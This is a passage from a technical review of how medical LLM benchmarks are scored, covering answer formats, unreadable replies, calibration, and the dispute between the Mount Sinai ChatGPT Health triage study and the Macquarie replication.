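> P(yes) = q_yes / (q_yes + q_no)

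If the variants of "yes" have a total probability of 0.25 and those of "no" have 0.60, with the rest on tokens such as "The", then P(yes) is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.60), or about 0.29.

Answers longer than one token, such as the names of diagnoses, are harder to compare because multiplying the token probabilities penalises long names. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities instead. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* uses this score but warns that it may reflect how fluent a phrase is rather than whether it is correct.

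Cloze scoring also requires access to the model's probabilities. Open models give full access, but Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because OpenAI does not expose their probabilities.

### Replies that the script cannot read

The share of unreadable replies varies widely by model and benchmark. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that regex parsing of multiple-choice answers almost never fails for most models on easy benchmarks, but fails for 47.4% of replies from a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model on MMLU-Pro and 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model on a set of school science questions. The EuroLLM model's score on those questions would almost entirely reflect how it formats its replies.

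A script can also misread a reply without any sign of an error. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely used regex for mathematics answers, which treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but this regex would record it as 1.

When some answers are missing, someone has to decide how to handle them. Suppose the hospital's script can extract an answer from 90 of 100 replies. Of those 90 patients, 14 were readmitted, and the model flagged 10 of them. The other 76 were not readmitted, and the model correctly answered "no" for 62. The remaining ten replies are blank, garbled or refusals, and six of those patients were readmitted.

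| What the hospital does with the ten replies | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 80.0% | 71.4% | 81.6% |
| Counts them as wrong | 72.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| Records them as "no" | 76.0% | 50.0% | 82.5% |

The model failed more often on patients who came back, perhaps because their notes were longer, so dropping its failed replies favours it here. In ClinicRealm, Zhu and colleagues instead assign a probability of 0.5 to every missing prediction.

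Published studies do not agree on how to score replies from which a script cannot extract an answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them. In its manual check of 500 replies, the script failed on 1.3%, because the model gave contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated itself endlessly. The paper calls these genuine failures of the model and gives that as a reason for excluding them. This seems backwards, because failures that are the model's fault should count in its score.

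Counting every unreadable reply as wrong can also distort comparisons between prompts. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models with compressed language and found that some seemed to become more accurate. For one Gemma 4 model on science and mathematics questions, at least part of the gain came from the script being able to read more of the short replies, as the share of readable answers rose from 49% to 88%. Fewer than 95% of answers were readable in 45 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

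A hospital that wants to know how its setup would work on the ward can reasonably count a blank as a failure, because a blank helps nobody. A researcher studying capability should repair the script or raise the output limit and run those cases again. Either way, the number of missing answers should be reported with the score.

### Giving the model a way to decline

If a discharge note lacks the information needed for a prediction, refusing to predict may be the best response, but a yes-or-no question doesn't offer "cannot tell" as an answer.

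Machcha and colleagues tested the effect of letting models abstain on medical exam questions. In one version, they added an option to abstain at a random position among each question's answer choices. In another, they had GPT-4.1-mini remove details essential to the answer, and in a third they did both.

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. The set is larger when the model is less certain. They used 30% of the questions to find a probability cut-off that keeps the correct answer in the set about 90% of the time, then applied it to the rest. If the cut-off is 0.2 and a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set is A and B.

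Adding the option to abstain increased most models' uncertainty much more than removing essential facts did. Solved examples, requests for reasoning and larger models made little difference to how often models abstained. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode switched on.

Human annotators also reviewed some of the questions with missing facts and judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them justified, so the test is too small to show much about whether the model abstained on the right questions. It does show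 that a model given the option to abstain may still fail to use it when it should.

If a hospital adds a "cannot tell" option to its readmission question, it should report how often the model chose it and how accurate the other answers were. Otherwise a model could reach high accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

### MedGemma and the order of the options

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested how much these choices matter for MedGemma, Google's open medical model. They used versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, and most of the tests were on 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. These are the results for the smaller model:

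| Method | Accuracy | Share of answers that were "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 51.8% | n/a |
| Direct question | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options only | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three solved examples and reasoning | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three solved examples | 35.7% | 76.0% |

Asking for reasoning lowered the score by 5.7 points, and adding examples lowered it by 11.9. The correct answer was A in only 32.2% of the questions, but the model chose A more often than that with every prompt, and the examples made this much worse.

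Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that step-by-step reasoning made the model abandon correct answers. With it, 750 right answers became wrong and 512 wrong answers became right. But they capped every reply at 256 tokens, and their regex took the first valid letter it found. In one published reply, the model went through the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", and the cap cut it off, so the script recorded A. They point out that the script failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of the reasoning replies, too few to explain the loss, but that figure leaves out replies in which it found the wrong letter. Misread answers therefore probably account for part of the 5.7-point drop in accuracy. The loss from adding examples to the prompt is harder to explain this way, since a model shown three one-letter answers will presumably reply with one letter.

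In the study's best-known result, the model changed its answer in 59.1% of cases on average when Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled the options, rotated them by one or two places, or swapped two wrong ones. Rotating them by one place reduced accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing.

A second experiment in the same paper makes the 27-point drop from rotating the options hard to believe. The researchers asked each of 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders and took a majority vote. The vote scored 49.0%, and single orders averaged 45.1%, with little variation. That average could hardly be so high if rotation lowered accuracy by 27 points. One possible explanation is that the script in the first experiment did not translate the new letters back to the original options. A model that kept choosing the same drug would then appear to change its answer, and would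 be marked correct only when the correct option stayed in place. This matches the results, where swapping two wrong options left accuracy at exactly 47.6%. The explanation is conjecture, but the researchers' published code should settle it. Order still matters somewhat, since the four orders agreed only 70% of the time.

Cloze scoring worked best for the smaller model, beating the direct question by 4.2 points. The larger model reached 64.5% with cloze scoring on 1,000 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare this with the 38.2% it scored in ordinary replies, but that result comes from a different set of questions, PubMedQA, so the 26-point gap does not measure the effect of cloze scoring.

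They also shortened the research abstracts in PubMedQA. The smaller model scored 45.8% with the full abstract, 34.5% with none, and either 44.5% or 13.8% with half, depending on which half. According to the paper's text, the score collapsed when the beginning was removed, so cuts should come from the end. In its table, however, the 13.8% came from keeping only the first half. The table is more plausible, because the concluding sentences alone gave 41.9% and the introductory ones 28.9%. A hospital that followed the advice in the text might cut off the most useful part of a document.

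### Inside a model as it picks a letter

Scores cannot show whether requiring a model to answer with a letter changes how it understands a case or only how it answers. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked inside three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They gave each model 60 patient descriptions and had it recommend one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. They presented each description with and without the request for a letter, keeping its wording the same.

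The effect of answering with a letter instead of in free text depended on the model. For patients described in everyday language, Gemma 4B was 16.7 points more accurate in free text, Gemma 12B was 10 points less accurate, and Qwen was 6.7 points less accurate, though Qwen's difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then reran every case with all 23 other assignments of the four options to letters. Gemma 4B's accuracy with letters rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. It did not consistently favor one letter, so the original order had somehow combined badly with its preferences among the recommendations. Reordering changed the other two models' accuracy by less than three percentage points.

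Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined what the models were representing by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. They picked three features per model that respond to medical text. These features were active while the model read the description, whichever format followed, but completely inactive at the last token before the letter. The most active features at that token were mostly tied to the answer instructions.

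The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. During the description, its AUROC was at least 0.95 for all three models in both formats. Just before the letter, it was 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen, which is close to guessing.

This fits the idea that the models understand the case equally well in both formats and that errors arise when they convert that understanding into a letter. But Qwen still answered most cases correctly by letter, so it must have used information about urgency that the classifier did not detect at that point. Three features are also a small sample of what a model represents. The evidence is correlational, and when the researchers altered the features linked to the format in Gemma 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed.

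### Three ways to get a probability

A hospital that wants to call its 50 highest-risk patients needs a probability for every patient, and there are three common ways to get it.

The first is the token probability of "yes", as in cloze scoring. It takes one pass through the model and gives a fine-grained number, but it works badly after reasoning. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to predict deaths among 3,228 intensive-care patients. When the models answered immediately, their confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient, so every probability of "yes" was close to 0 or 1 and ranking the patients was almost impossible. Most of its explanations ended in a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer token then only repeated.

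The token probability of an answer also depends on the prompt before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five small models had already given to general questions and measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts. This probability separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.57 when measured after the bare question and 0.76 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answers. The models' stated confidence scored 0.70, so either method could look better, depending on the prompt used to measure token probability.

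Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in the subtitle of a paper on diagnosis, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The probability of the token "yes" measures how likely the model is to write "yes". A model that consistently estimates a patient's risk at 20% could therefore answer "no" almost every time, which would put the probability of "yes" near zero.

The second method is to ask the model for a percentage, as the hospital's prompt does and as ClinicRealm did. It works with any model, including reasoning models behind an API. But models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right, according to research summarised in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*.

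The third method is to ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero and count the share of "yes" answers. This also works with any model, but the estimate is coarse because ten samples allow only eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

Suppose a model would answer "yes" for four patients with probabilities of 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, and the first two were in fact readmitted. The ranking is perfect, so the true AUROC is 1. If each probability is estimated from ten sampled answers, the chance of no "yes" at all is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, for the first patient, and 54%, 66% and 82% for the others. About 13% of the time, none of the four gets a "yes", so all are tied and the measured AUROC is 0.5, because each tied pair counts as half. Averaged over all possible results, the measured AUROC would be about 0.64. Even 100 samples per patient would not reliably separate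 the first two, because the sampling error at 8% is about 2.7 points and their probabilities differ by only 2.

The NYU study counted GPT-4o's choices over ten runs. Ties may explain part of the model's poor result, but the study did not measure how much.

### Recalibrating with a few local labels

Whichever method produces the probabilities, they are often far too high or too low for a particular hospital. A small set of labelled cases can correct this without any change to the model, using a formula known as Platt scaling:

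> p' = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, and σ turns that number back into a probability. The value of a stretches or compresses the probabilities, and b shifts them all up or down. The software picks the a and b that best fit the labelled cases. For example, the model gave the heart-failure patient a probability of 0.55, whose logit is 0.20. If a is 1 and b is −1.3, the result is σ(−1.1), or 0.25. If a is positive, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same.

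In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights that gives a probability for each answer option in a single pass and writes no text. They adapted an open model by training it on notes from MIMIC-IV, then used it to predict outcomes for patients in the same collection. They call the predictions zero-shot because the model had no labels for these outcomes, but it had already trained on notes from the same hospital as the test patients.

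MedJev had an AUROC of 0.926 when predicting, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. XGBoost, a conventional model trained on up to 1,000 labelled cases, scored 0.902, and the difference could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model MedJev is derived from, scored 0.899, so most of MedJev's ability to rank patients did not depend on MIMIC notes.

MedJev's raw probabilities were far too high to use. They averaged a 31.2% risk of death, when 2.6% of patients died. Recalibration on local labels cut the calibration error from 0.286 to 0.007, and 50 labels were enough to cut it to about 0.03. But a low calibration error doesn't by itself make predictions useful, since giving every patient a 2.6% risk would also have almost no calibration error. Fifty random admissions would include about one death, so they could show little except that deaths are rare. The recalibrated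 probabilities are useful because they have the right average and also rank patients well by risk.

Recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking. For readmission within 30 days, it cut MedJev's calibration error from 0.272 to 0.024, but the AUROC stayed at 0.671, against 0.684 for XGBoost. For admission from the emergency department, predicted at triage, MedJev scored 0.745 and XGBoost 0.809. Lee and colleagues suggest that such decisions depend partly on a hospital's own policies and resources, which a model can learn only from local cases. XGBoost matched MedJev on admission after about 200 labels and on readmission after about 1,000, but did not match it on deaths with the labels available.

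## One emergency triage test under several answer formats

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions from the public. Within days, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage, meaning whether it tells people to seek care as urgently as they need it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*) that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, each time advising a visit to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department.

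A group at Macquarie University later tested six other models on the same emergencies. The models' under-triage rates ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the cases and how the models had to answer.

### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to an asthma attack. Each had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as laboratory values, for a total of 60 vignettes (short written patient cases). The researchers varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the message included a misleading comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether something like poor insurance made care hard to get. This produced 16 variants of each vignette and 960 replies. They typed every prompt into a new conversation on the ChatGPT Health website.

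The prompt combined features of a patient's message and an exam question. It was a first-person request for help, but it listed the symptoms and history under headings. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence from 0 to 100%. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

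Three of the authors, all physicians, set the correct level for each vignette from clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the other half, which had one correct answer each:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Replies | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
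| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. At the lower end it was too cautious, mostly by sending people to a scheduled appointment when they could have stayed at home. It never sent any of these patients to the emergency department.

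### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The under-triage rate is 33 of 64 replies. The replies cover four vignettes about only two patients, each described with and without test results.

One case is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised and the peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, is about 62% of normal. The other case is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and mildly nauseated. His test results show diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

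The 16 variants add little independent evidence, because most of them didn't change the answer. One of the journal's reviewers made this point in the *Peer Review File* (2026), writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The same reviewer had already asked whether four emergency vignettes could support the paper's main claim.

In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 replies. If the paper had pooled these with the original emergencies, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither the original rate nor the pooled one is the true rate, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write. The results better support a narrower finding, that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health recognised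 classic emergencies but often told one asthma patient, and sometimes one diabetic patient, to wait for a doctor's appointment.

### The first replication

In March 2026 the Macquarie group (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera) attributed triage failures to the answer format in a preprint, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested five general models through APIs: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

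The researchers generated their own 17 scenarios with language models under a physician's direction. In one condition, the tested models had to follow Mount Sinai's rules and answer with a letter. In the other, they received a message like one a patient might type, with no rules, and replied in free text. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also among the tested models, then assigned each free-text reply a level from A to D. On matched cases, accuracy was 63.6% under the rules and 70.1% without them.

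The result that drew attention came from the group's own asthma case, which they ran 25 times per model in each format:

| Model | Correct with a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested Mount Sinai's other rules one at a time on the asthma case and a ketoacidosis case. Their results don't support their claim that telling a model to use only the information in the message disables its medical knowledge. With that rule, GPT-5.2 went from 7 correct answers in 10 to 5, Gemini 3 Flash went from 5 to 6, and both Claude models stayed at 10. Forbidding questions or limiting the reply to 150 words also changed little. Removing the letter was the only change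 that brought every model to 10 out of 10.

The preprint's title generalized far too much from one asthma case, and some of the evidence against it was in the same preprint. When the researchers ran Mount Sinai's prompts for the asthma and ketoacidosis patients, in the versions without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 16 variants of each case, even with the forced-letter format that had supposedly made it fail. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect on the researchers' own asthma case, recommended the emergency department in only 7 of 16 variants for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis.

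Removing the answer rules from the original prompts did not reliably help either. With the original asthma prompt, two of the five models recommended the emergency department. Without the rules, only one reply in ten did.

### The same test on Mount Sinai's own vignettes

The group then ran a second study on the plain variant of all 60 original vignettes, which had no misleading comment or obstacle to care. They tested six models twice, including GPT-5.3 Instant and the same Claude and Gemini models as before.

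This time they separated the wording of the case from the format of the answer. They rewrote each vignette as a patient's message while trying to keep every fact, and a physician on the team checked the rewrites. He or she judged that eight of the 60 did not convey the same urgency as the original, and the group replaced eight rewrites before the final test. These are the overall accuracies:

| | Answer with a letter | Answer in free text |
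|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Free text no longer scored higher than a single-letter answer. The format made almost no difference with Mount Sinai's wording, and free text scored 5.7 points lower with a patient's wording. The best combination was the patient's message followed by an instruction to answer with one letter only. The researchers' significance tests treat replies to the same scenario as independent, so differences of a few points are less certain than their p-values imply.

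The differences were much larger for the four emergency vignettes. The next table counts the replies scored as under-triage. The free-text column gives a range where the two judges, again language models, disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health (Mount Sinai's test) | Six models, exact prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
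| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 50% is almost the same as Mount Sinai's headline figure, but Mount Sinai got its rate by requiring a letter as the answer, while the Macquarie group got theirs by removing that requirement.

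Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why their two studies had opposite results. First, some patient messages in the March study left out measurements that the later rewrites kept. Second, the March study removed the system prompt and the answer format together, so it could not separate their effects. Third, and most important, someone has to turn free text into a letter before a script can score it.

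### Why "be seen today" counted as an error

Every free-text reply that the judges marked as under-triage received a C. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. For the asthma patient without test results, they advised being seen within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department.

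Mount Sinai's scale has no level for same-day care. Level C means care within a day or two and level D means care now, so same-day advice has to be scored as one or the other. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient's condition changed, so they scored same-day advice as C. When the models had to pick the letter themselves, they chose D for the ketoacidosis case in all 12 runs.

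The judges ignored a part of the advice that could have decided what the patient did. One reply told him to go to the emergency department if his glucose was above 250, and in the version of the vignette with test results it is 320. A patient who measured his glucose and followed the advice would have gone, although the reply would have counted as a missed emergency. A real patient, however, might not measure it, or might remember only "be seen today".

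Such conditional advice was the usual free-text answer. The researchers searched all 720 replies for typical phrases and found that 60% made more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. These percentages are approximate because they come from a phrase search, and no one read every reply.

The scoring step does not explain every result. The asthma patient without test results got a C in most runs under every format, including when the models chose the letter themselves, so in this case the models did advise less urgent care than Mount Sinai's physicians wanted.

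The argument about ketoacidosis also has a gap. In the discussion, Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that identical advice scores as D when the model gives it as a letter, but they never scored the same reply both ways. They asked each model twice, once for free text and once for a letter, and asking for a letter may have changed the advice. They acknowledge this in their limitations. A cleaner test would be to ask the model for a letter straight after its free-text advice and compare that letter with the one the judges chose.

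### The audit of the graders

The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of free-text replies overall, and more often on the emergencies. In one condition, the researchers kept Mount Sinai's wording and deleted only the answer rules. Of the six replies about the ketoacidosis patient without test results, one judge found that one recommended the emergency department, and the other found that five did. Across all four emergency vignettes in that condition, the under-triage rate was 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other. The published figure of 35.4% is the average.

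A physician on the team therefore audited a sample of 24 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones, and looked again at the 15 most contested. In all 15, the physician read the model's recommendation the same way as at least one judge, so the judges were mostly not misreading the text.

The physician's larger disagreement was with the reference labels. The physician's own view of the right level of care fell within Mount Sinai's range for fewer than half of the 15 contested replies. The physician disagreed with the D label for the asthma patient and rated the models' advice safe in 20 of 23 replies.

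The audit is limited because it relies on one physician, who belongs to the team criticising the benchmark, and on a small sample chosen for being hard. Three Mount Sinai physicians had used guidelines to reach the opposite view of the asthma case. They point out that rising carbon dioxide is an early sign that a patient is no longer breathing well enough, and they write that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. That argument is stronger for the version with test results than for the version without them, which kept its D label after the researchers removed the carbon dioxide reading.

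After its second study, the Macquarie group changed its paper's title from *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The group also states that its earlier claim, that natural conversation rescues triage, does not hold in general. The March result is therefore best cited together with the correction.

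### Mount Sinai's defence and OpenAI's objection

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the Macquarie study in print, but the reviewer who questioned the four vignettes had already raised its main objection during peer review. The reviewer suggested letting the model answer openly and mapping its replies onto the four levels. The team declined, arguing that a fixed format makes the results reproducible and leaves less room for interpretation afterwards. That defence is reasonable, because the Macquarie judges disagreed widely on some replies.

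They also disclosed that they had tried only one prompt template. They added to the paper that a forced letter answer does not capture the hedged advice an open conversation might produce.

Their other argument is weaker. They write that ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages of real patients than with the clean, well-organised vignettes. They had been more careful with another reviewer, saying that the size and direction of the difference would need direct testing. The Macquarie results support that caution, since using the patient's wording raised accuracy when the models answered with a letter and lowered it when they answered freely.

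According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for making one triage decision from one prompt. Pulse reports that OpenAI also said it continually updates the model. The objection about conversation is fair, because the prompt ruled out the questions that models in the Macquarie study often asked. But it doesn't show that conversation would make triage safer. That depends on whether the model asks the right question and the patient stays to answer it, and Mount Sinai's study tested neither.

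Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment, including in their own work. They propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it decides. Mount Sinai's vignettes already contain most of what such a script needs. Researchers could start with the symptoms-only version and, if the model asks about glucose or ketones, supply the values from the version with test results. They could then score the model's final advice and see which models never asked.

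### What the answer format cannot explain

The second Macquarie study is good evidence that answer format can change a measured under-triage rate by 30 percentage points or more. The group never tested ChatGPT Health, however, so the study is poor evidence that it was safe. For asthma with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 13 of 16 replies. The six other models did so in none of 12 with the same rules and the same forced-letter format, so the format can't explain that gap.

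One possible reason is the model. Mount Sinai's log lists a "gpt-5-mini thinking" model behind ChatGPT Health, which is presumably smaller than most of the models in the Macquarie study. OpenAI's hidden instructions to the chatbot might also have mattered.

The variants are a third possible explanation. The Macquarie group used only the plain one. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%), much closer to the other models' 17%, but four replies are too few to settle this. Mount Sinai found that misleading comments had no significant effect on clear-cut cases, though they shifted the answers in borderline ones, from 3.3% to 13.3% of replies.

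At least one other model was easier to mislead. In the March study, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all eight variants without a misleading comment, but in only one of the eight with it. The letter doesn't explain the difference, since it was there in both sets. The second study left out the variants with the comment, so its 17% may make some of the models look better than they are.

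Mount Sinai's other main finding concerns a "Help is available" banner that ChatGPT Health can show, with a link to a suicide and crisis line. API tests do not cover this banner. The researchers tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, 16 times each, and the banner appeared in only four of the vignettes. For one patient, it appeared every time when the message contained only symptoms, but never when the researchers added normal laboratory results. The banner is separate from the text of the reply, so the dispute over letter answers does not affect its scoring. The exam-like prompt might still have influenced when the banner appeared, which a test with ordinary messages could check.

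### Later tests

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that the team plans to keep testing new versions of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, does substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant on a set of health evaluations. The evaluations measure, among other things, whether the model refers patients to more urgent care when it should, but the published gain averages many qualities, so it can't be compared with the 52%.

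*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst. Under-triage in high-risk cases was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure comes from 50 replies, so the 8% is four errors. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the lower rates may reflect easier cases as well as better models.

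A forced choice does not always produce large numbers of missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 112 psychiatric vignettes on a scale from A to D and together under-triaged emergencies 23 times. Their stated confidence would have helped catch very few missed emergencies, and the same was true in Mount Sinai's study. The 15 chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors, as they did in 95.6% of all their ratings. In Mount Sinai's study, ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and it did not predict which answers were correct among variants of the same vignette.

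*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that give a probability for every triage level instead of a single letter or free text. The probabilities can show when a model is split between C and D, which a single letter hides and a judge reading free text has to guess. The best models were right on 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real ones, though the algorithm may also be wrong. They were more useful for spotting emergencies early, with an AUROC of 0.87 from a few basic facts about the patient. If a clinic accepted a 5% error rate, the best model could classify about half of users as emergency or non-emergency, and the rest would go on to the full assessment.

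## How test cases, reference labels and graders shape the score

The argument over ChatGPT Health was partly about four vignettes and about one asthma label that a physician outside the Mount Sinai team rejected. Other medical tests also depend on which cases are selected, which answer is considered correct, and how a person or program compares the model's reply with that answer.

### Exam questions, vignettes and patient records

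An exam question describes an invented patient in a paragraph that contains every fact needed to answer, and it usually offers four or five answers, one of them correct. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of medicine and can apply it to a tidy description, but not that it could find the important line in forty pages of notes. A high score can also hide weak reasoning, because, as *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out, a model can name the right diagnosis without guideline evidence and without considering the alternatives.

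Strong models already score high on some of these tests. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, reran eight benchmarks on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It dropped three knowledge tests because the best three models each scored at least 85 out of 100, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

Vignettes let researchers change one detail and see whether the advice changes. But whoever writes the vignette decides how typical the patient looks. Real clinics see many patients who fit no textbook description, so McKinney and colleagues suggest testing on consecutive cases.

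Real records contain the clutter, gaps and contradictions that exam authors remove. They can also reveal the answer. For example, McKinney and colleagues say that a test of whether a model can identify sepsis should not include the antibiotics that doctors gave afterwards. They call the use of such later information temporal leakage. The discharge summaries in ClinicRealm have a similar problem.

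### MR-Bench: the same models on exams and on records

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested 13 open medical models, none with more than 10 billion weights, and the general models they were tuned from. They ran every model on eight existing question sets, including MedQA, and on MR-Bench, a new test built from 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV.

In one MR-Bench task, the model reads the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, then picks the missing drugs from eight options. Many of the wrong options interact dangerously with the right drug. In the other task, the model picks the procedures the patient had, and the wrong options come from other patients' records. The table shows average accuracy for five of the medical models.

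| Medical model | General model behind it | Exams, before and after medical tuning | MR-Bench, before and after medical tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| m1-7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% → 59.8% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 58.5% | 28.5% → 43.3% |

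MedGemma and m1 scored higher than their base models on exams but lower on hospital records. Chance could explain m1's loss of 1.3 points, but not MedGemma's loss of ten, most of which came from choosing procedures. These were the only two models that regressed this way in the results of Ren and colleagues, who write that "several" did. Ten of the 13 models improved on both tests, and one, ClinicalGPT-R1, did worse on both, apparently because its published weights are faulty.

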